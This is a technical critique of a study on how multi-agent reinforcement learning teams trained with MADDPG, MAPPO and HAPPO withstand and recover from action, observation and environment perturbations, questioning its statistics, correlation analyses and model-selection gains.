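1. Train teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks, using the same default settings everywhere.
2. Change one training setting at a time, such as the size of the neural networks, and train again.
3. Freeze each team and measure its return without disturbance, during each of 13 perturbations, and after each of them.

The last step gives 1 + 13 + 13 = 27 scores per team. With 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 model variants, the total is 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620.

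A "run" is therefore one evaluation of a trained team. The formula implies 3,060 teams with 27 related scores each, so the study provides far less evidence than 82,620 independent runs would. Action perturbations account for 12 of the 27 scores, or 36,720 runs. The experiment took about 230,000 GPU hours.

The source of the number 34 is unclear. The formula has no factor for the three algorithms, and the published list of settings contains 28 alternatives to the defaults. With the defaults included, that makes 29 variants, or 69 if each algorithm's variants count separately. The study is large on any of these counts, but anyone repeating it would need to know which one is right.

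| Environment | Tasks | Agents | Actions | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6, such as swinging a cup or catching an object | 2 | Continuous | About 80 |
| Drones | 6, such as holding a formation or swapping positions among obstacles | 2 in at least two of the tasks | Continuous | About 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3: one grid of signals and two convoys of cars | 25 signals, or 7 to 8 cars | Discrete | About 1,000 |
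| Voltage | 3 power networks | 6, 22 and 38 | Continuous | About 200 |

All the tests took place in simulators, although Li and colleagues call these environments real-world. The hand and drone simulators model existing robots, and the voltage tasks use data from real grids. They left out the one traffic task based on an actual street network, 28 junctions in Monaco, because its agents have different kinds of observations and actions. The remaining traffic-signal task uses an artificial five-by-five grid of junctions.

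At least eight of the 18 tasks have only two agents, so perturbing one agent in those tasks perturbs half the team. Evidence about scope in large teams comes mainly from the signal grid and the two bigger power networks.

Of the 13 perturbations, six alter actions, six alter observations, and one changes a property of the environment, such as the mass of an object or the demand for electricity. The action and observation tests both apply random, greedy or learned disturbances, either to all agents or to one. The environment score is the worst result from 50 sampled environments.

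The stated rates are 0.1 when all agents are attacked and 0.2 when only one is. The appendix, however, gives the learned one-agent adversary a probability of 1, so it attacks its target five times as often as the random and greedy versions do. A sample command in the appendix also differs from the text, attacking one agent's observations with a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The command may only illustrate the syntax, but comparing new results with these requires knowing which values the reported runs used.

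### Undisturbed return as a guide to robustness

Li and colleagues found that choosing the team with the highest undisturbed return, without running stress tests, works reasonably well for mild perturbations but less well as the perturbations become more damaging.

They first calculated, for each perturbation, how strongly undisturbed return correlates with return under that perturbation. They then compared the strength of this correlation with the percentage of return that the perturbation destroys. The two follow each other closely, with a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. (The coefficients are positive although the link weakens with damage, presumably because the calculation treats a loss as a negative change.)

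Simple arithmetic would produce much of this pattern. Suppose a team's undisturbed return is C and a perturbation costs it L, so that its robustness score is C − L. If C and L vary independently from team to team, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_L, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(C,\,C-L)=\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_L^2}}$$

With σ_C = 10, the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.71 to 0.32 as the standard deviation of the losses rises from 3 to 10 to 30. A mild perturbation barely changes the returns, so the best team usually remains the best. The high correlation in such cases does not mean that training for a high return has made the team robust to perturbations.

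The pattern is less regular for action perturbations, where the coefficient for robustness is 0.37 (p = 0.19). Without MADDPG, the coefficient is 0.69 for robustness and 0.91 for resilience. The 0.37 measures how regularly the correlation between undisturbed return and robustness weakens as the damage grows, not the correlation itself. Leaving out MADDPG makes the weakening more regular, but doesn't necessarily make undisturbed return a better predictor.

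The change from 0.37 to 0.69 may also be partly due to chance. If each point in this analysis is one test on one algorithm, the six action tests and three algorithms give 18 points, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. With so few points, even a high coefficient may not be statistically significant, as is the case for the environment test's 0.99.

Li and colleagues report that undisturbed return correlates only weakly with robustness in the action tests overall, because MADDPG is more robust in them than its undisturbed return suggests. A developer choosing between MADDPG and MAPPO for a machine with unreliable actuators should therefore run the action tests on both.

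### Are one-agent and all-agents results uncorrelated?

Li and colleagues tested whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another by correlating the teams' scores for every pair of perturbations. They then sorted these correlations into groups and ran an analysis of variance, which calculates F, the ratio of the variation between group averages to the variation within groups. A large F means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences between groups.

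The table gives the published F values. The last two columns follow from these values and their degrees of freedom by arithmetic.

| Grouping | Score | F | Correlations in the analysis | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type (observation, action, environment) | Robustness | 9.53 | 156 | 11% |
| Type | Resilience | 14.51 | 156 | 16% |
| Scope (one agent, all agents) | Robustness | 4.36 | 144 | 3% |
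| Scope | Resilience | 7.00 | 144 | 5% |

All four results are significant at the 5% level, according to the published calculation. But scope explains only 3% to 5% of the variation in the correlations, much less than the type of perturbation does.

The number of correlations is also too high. Correlation is symmetric, so 13 tests have only 78 distinct pairs, and the 12 tests that come in both scopes have 66. Since 156 is twice 78, the analysis appears to have counted every pair twice, which roughly doubles F without adding information. If each pair counts once and the explained share stays the same, F for scope falls to about 2.0 for robustness and 3.2 for resilience, both below the threshold of about 4.0. F for type falls to 4.7 and 7.1, still above its threshold of about 3.1.

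The 144 correlations in the scope analysis are harder to explain, because counting each of the 66 pairs among 12 tests twice gives only 132. Taking each test's correlations with the 12 others, and grouping them by that test's type or scope, would produce both 156 and 144. Thirteen tests give 156 values, and leaving out the environment test's own 12, because it has no one-agent version, gives 144.

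If this is what happened, the scope analysis doesn't answer the question. Every correlation between a one-agent test and an all-agents test would appear once in each group, adding the same amount to both averages and canceling out of the difference. The result would show only that one-agent tests and all-agents tests differ in how well they correlate among themselves or with the environment test.

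The analysis may also have compared same-scope pairs with mixed pairs and included each test's correlation with itself, which would also give a total of 144 (132 + 12). A self-correlation is always 1, and all twelve would belong to the same-scope group. If scope had no effect and the other correlations averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.165, the twelve self-correlations alone would produce an F of about 4.4, almost exactly the published value for robustness.

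These are inferences from the degrees of freedom, and checking the analysis code could show that they are wrong. A cleaner analysis would count each pair once and compare the 30 same-scope pairs with the 36 mixed ones. Because the pairs share tests and so are not independent, an analyst could then split the 12 tests into two groups of six in all 462 possible ways and count how many splits produce a difference at least as large as the split by scope does.

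Even a significant difference would not make the results uncorrelated. If same-scope tests had an average correlation of 0.7 and mixed pairs 0.6, the difference might be significant, but a team that did well in one scope would still usually do well in the other. The text of the study gives F values for the differences but no average correlation between the scopes. The abstract gives the example of a policy that withstands action noise on all agents but may fail under observation noise on one, which doesn't isolate the effect of scope because the type of noise changes too.

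The correlations are also hard to interpret because they use returns instead of losses. Two returns from the same team share its undisturbed return, so they can correlate even if the weaknesses behind them are unrelated. In the notation above, if two tests cause independent losses and each loss has the same variance as C, the returns have a correlation of 0.5.

Unequal budgets can have the opposite effect. On the largest power network, the all-agents test delivers 19 times as many hits as the random or greedy one-agent test. Suppose both tests measure exactly the same weakness, so that every team's loss in one is 19 times its loss in the other. With standard deviations of 10 for undisturbed return and 2 and 38 for the losses, the two scores have a correlation of only 0.44:

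$$\frac{10^2+2\times 38}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+38^2}}\approx 0.44$$

A low correlation would then reflect the number of hits, although scope made no difference to which teams were vulnerable.

The study's data could separate these effects. In the two-agent tasks, the random and greedy tests have equal budgets in both scopes, so comparing losses on those tasks would isolate the effect of scope, at least for very small teams. Li and colleagues recommend testing both scopes, and the arithmetic for the ten drones is enough to justify this. We don't yet know how often trained controllers change rank when the scope changes.

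### MADDPG and its exploration noise

MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO do not differ significantly in overall robustness or resilience. MADDPG does better when actions are perturbed, while the other two do better when observations are perturbed.

Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to its exploration noise, which continues throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO also explore randomly at first, but their policies become nearly deterministic as they improve. The cliff-walking example supports this explanation, because Sarsa keeps its distance from the edge only while the random moves continue.

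MADDPG's default settings in the study also fit this explanation. Basic MADDPG evaluates an action using one reward and the critic's estimate of what follows, which assumes no further noise, as in Q-learning. Here the critic learned from 20 steps of rewards at a time. Unless the program corrected for the noise, those rewards included losses from later random errors, so the critic could learn to favor actions that leave a margin for error.

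However, the default noise is small, so the margin may not be wide enough for a test that replaces whole actions. Li and colleagues also suggest that the trained policies retain some randomness, but MADDPG's policies are deterministic once the exploration noise is off, so any lasting benefit has to come from what the policies learned.

The study includes MADDPG teams trained with noise scales from 0.001 to 1, which allows a more direct test of the explanation. If the noise protects against action perturbations, teams trained with more of it should withstand them better, at least until it prevents them from learning the task. The reported effect of more noise varies by task. In a regression estimating how much each setting contributed to the best combination of settings, no noise level has a significant weight for robustness. But that regression covers all 13 perturbations, so it might miss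 a benefit limited to action tests. Separate action-test scores for each noise level would be more informative.

According to the appendix, MADDPG's unusual results come largely from perturbations of a single agent. This is in tension with the claim about scope. Exploration noise disturbs every agent slightly at every step, so if it protects a team against large errors by one agent, robustness to one scope of perturbation has carried over to the other.

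Part of MADDPG's advantage may instead come from the greedy test. MADDPG teams probably faced the lowest-Q rule and the others the least-likely-action rule, which may have been more severe. Random replacement treats all three algorithms alike, so its scores would give the fairest comparison, but Li and colleagues do not say how much of the advantage appears in those scores.

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected the scores more than changing the algorithm did, so different defaults might have produced a different ranking. One way to test the noise explanation is to train MADDPG with noise that fades to zero and see whether the advantage disappears.

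### Shared networks and random exploration

Agents can share one policy network or each have their own. Sharing lets every agent learn from the others' experience, and MAPPO's developers considered it important to the algorithm's success. But Li and colleagues found that sharing often lowered undisturbed return, robustness and resilience on their tasks.

They measured the effect of each setting as a percentage:

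$$\text{change}=\frac{R_{\text{variant}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

The denominator is the improvement from ordinary training. Suppose an untrained team scores −100 and a variant beats the default team by 10 units. The change is 20% if the default team scores −50, but 500% if it barely learned and scores −98. This may explain why changing one setting could alter robustness by as much as 1,123%. The study limits extreme values before averaging, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

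The evidence against sharing networks is a paired t-test, which checks whether an average difference is large compared with its scatter. The result, t(161) = 7.01, implies 162 comparisons, which matches 18 tasks times three algorithms times three scores. The test therefore seems to include HAPPO, which cannot share networks. The three scores for each team are also closely related. Without HAPPO, and with one score per task and algorithm, 36 comparisons remain. If the average difference and scatter stayed the same, t would fall to about 3.3, which is still significant, so sharing probably does lower performance on these tasks.

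It doesn't do so everywhere. As a check, Li and colleagues trained MAPPO on six standard tasks and measured returns without perturbations:

| Task | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −11.48 | −11.40 |
| Spreading out over landmarks | −27.56 | −27.25 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 18.62 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2 stalkers and 3 zealots | 28.74 | 25.21 |
| Walking robot with four legs, four agents | 12,256 | 17,261 |
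| Running robot, six agents | 19,273 | 28,280 |

Sharing helps the marines, who all have the same abilities, but harms the robots, whose joints have different jobs. The study therefore recommends sharing for teams of similar agents, and cites traffic control as a case where it worked well in combination with other settings. Elsewhere it lists traffic among the environments where agents need different strategies and sharing does harm, and it doesn't reconcile the two statements.

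Li and colleagues suggest that sharing also makes a team more vulnerable, because a shared policy is built on the assumption that every agent follows it, which fails when a teammate is perturbed. This is plausible, since agents that have only worked with near-copies of themselves may respond badly to one that behaves differently. But a lower return under perturbation could simply result from the lower undisturbed return. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how much return the shared and separate versions lose when perturbed.

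For MAPPO and HAPPO, more exploration improved all three scores, with t(107) = 6.64. These algorithms explore because of an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The study varied the weight of this bonus from 0.0001 to 0.1. Again, the comparisons include three related scores for each task and algorithm, and counting only one score for each would reduce t to about 3.8.

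With an entropy bonus, a policy can become more decisive when the reward for accuracy outweighs the bonus. MADDPG's added noise, by contrast, keeps the same scale however well the team performs, and too much of it can push a good policy into dangerous situations. Li and colleagues therefore recommend strong exploration for MAPPO and HAPPO but only moderate exploration for MADDPG. The entropy bonus result combines all kinds of perturbation, so it does not show that exploration helps specifically with random or hostile actions.

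### What the resilience scores measure

Robustness and resilience correlate when perturbations are mild but only slightly when they are severe. This is partly because a mild perturbation leaves a team's shared return close to its undisturbed level both during and after the disturbance.

A team's robustness and resilience scores can differ. In one example, two drones each have their own goal, and a greedy attack slightly distorts what both observe. They reach the right area but keep drifting away from their exact goal positions. When the attack stops, they fly to their goals normally, so the team is resilient but not robust.

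In the other example, two drones share a goal, and the perturbation adds more and larger obstacles. The drones still arrive, with minor collisions. The resilience test then removes the extra obstacles and starts a new episode from the state the drones had reached, close to the goal. One drone accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and neither settles properly. This team is robust but not resilient. (The appendix has the two labels the wrong way round, but its descriptions match the definitions in the main text.)

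The drones overshot because they were closer to the goal than at the start of an ordinary episode, and training had given them little practice with short flights. The obstacles had not damaged anything or left the drones in a difficult position. Li and colleagues explain that the observations were similar enough to familiar ones that the policy responded as usual, although the situation called for gentler control. A low resilience score can therefore mean that a team is bad at starting from unfamiliar states, including easy ones. Training from more varied starting states might fix this without any exposure to perturbations.

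Both examples concern observations or the environment. Recovery from an action perturbation depends on how long the effects of a wrong action last. An inverter returns to a correct setting within one control step, so the resilience score on a power network is likely to be close to the ordinary return. If a random command makes a robot hand drop an object, later commands may be unable to retrieve it. A queue at a junction is somewhere in between. Average resilience over all 18 tasks combines these cases, so it is a poor guide to how a particular machine will recover.

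Recovery also depends on when the perturbation stops. A hand that drops a cup in the last second of a test starts its recovery without the cup, even if it performed well until then. To measure recovery as a skill, a tester could save a fixed set of perturbed states and start every team from them, so that teams that avoid bad states no longer get an easier recovery test.

### Choosing models by the scores they report

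Some of the study's improvements come from selecting models by their test scores. Early stopping, one of the settings, evaluates a team at intervals during training and saves the version with the highest sum of undisturbed return, robustness and resilience. On average, the saved version scored 2.85%, 13.62% and 2.48% higher on these measures than the final version. The sum cannot fall on the evaluations used for selection, because the final version is one of the candidates.

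Some of the gain may therefore be luck, just as the lowest of several one-agent scores tends to exaggerate the damage. Testing the selected version on new episodes would remove this bias, but it would not show how the team handles other failures, because the selection favours versions that cope with these 13.

Luck in selecting settings may also have inflated the largest improvements. For each task, Li and colleagues chose the combination of settings with the best total score and reported average gains of 52.60% in undisturbed return, 34.78% in robustness and 60.34% in resilience. When they used the chosen settings with ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, the corresponding gains over ERNIE with default settings were 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. Luck in the original selection can't easily explain the ERNIE gains because those teams were newly trained, but the percentages may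 be inflated where ERNIE learned little with the default settings.

The default models were not selected this way, so the problem hardly affects the comparison between scopes or MADDPG's advantage in the action tests. Both findings still depend on a single set of experiments, which no independent group appears to have repeated. A repeat could use fewer than 82,620 runs. For scope, it would be enough to test the default teams with random replacement at equal budgets, perturb each agent in turn, and publish the loss for every team.
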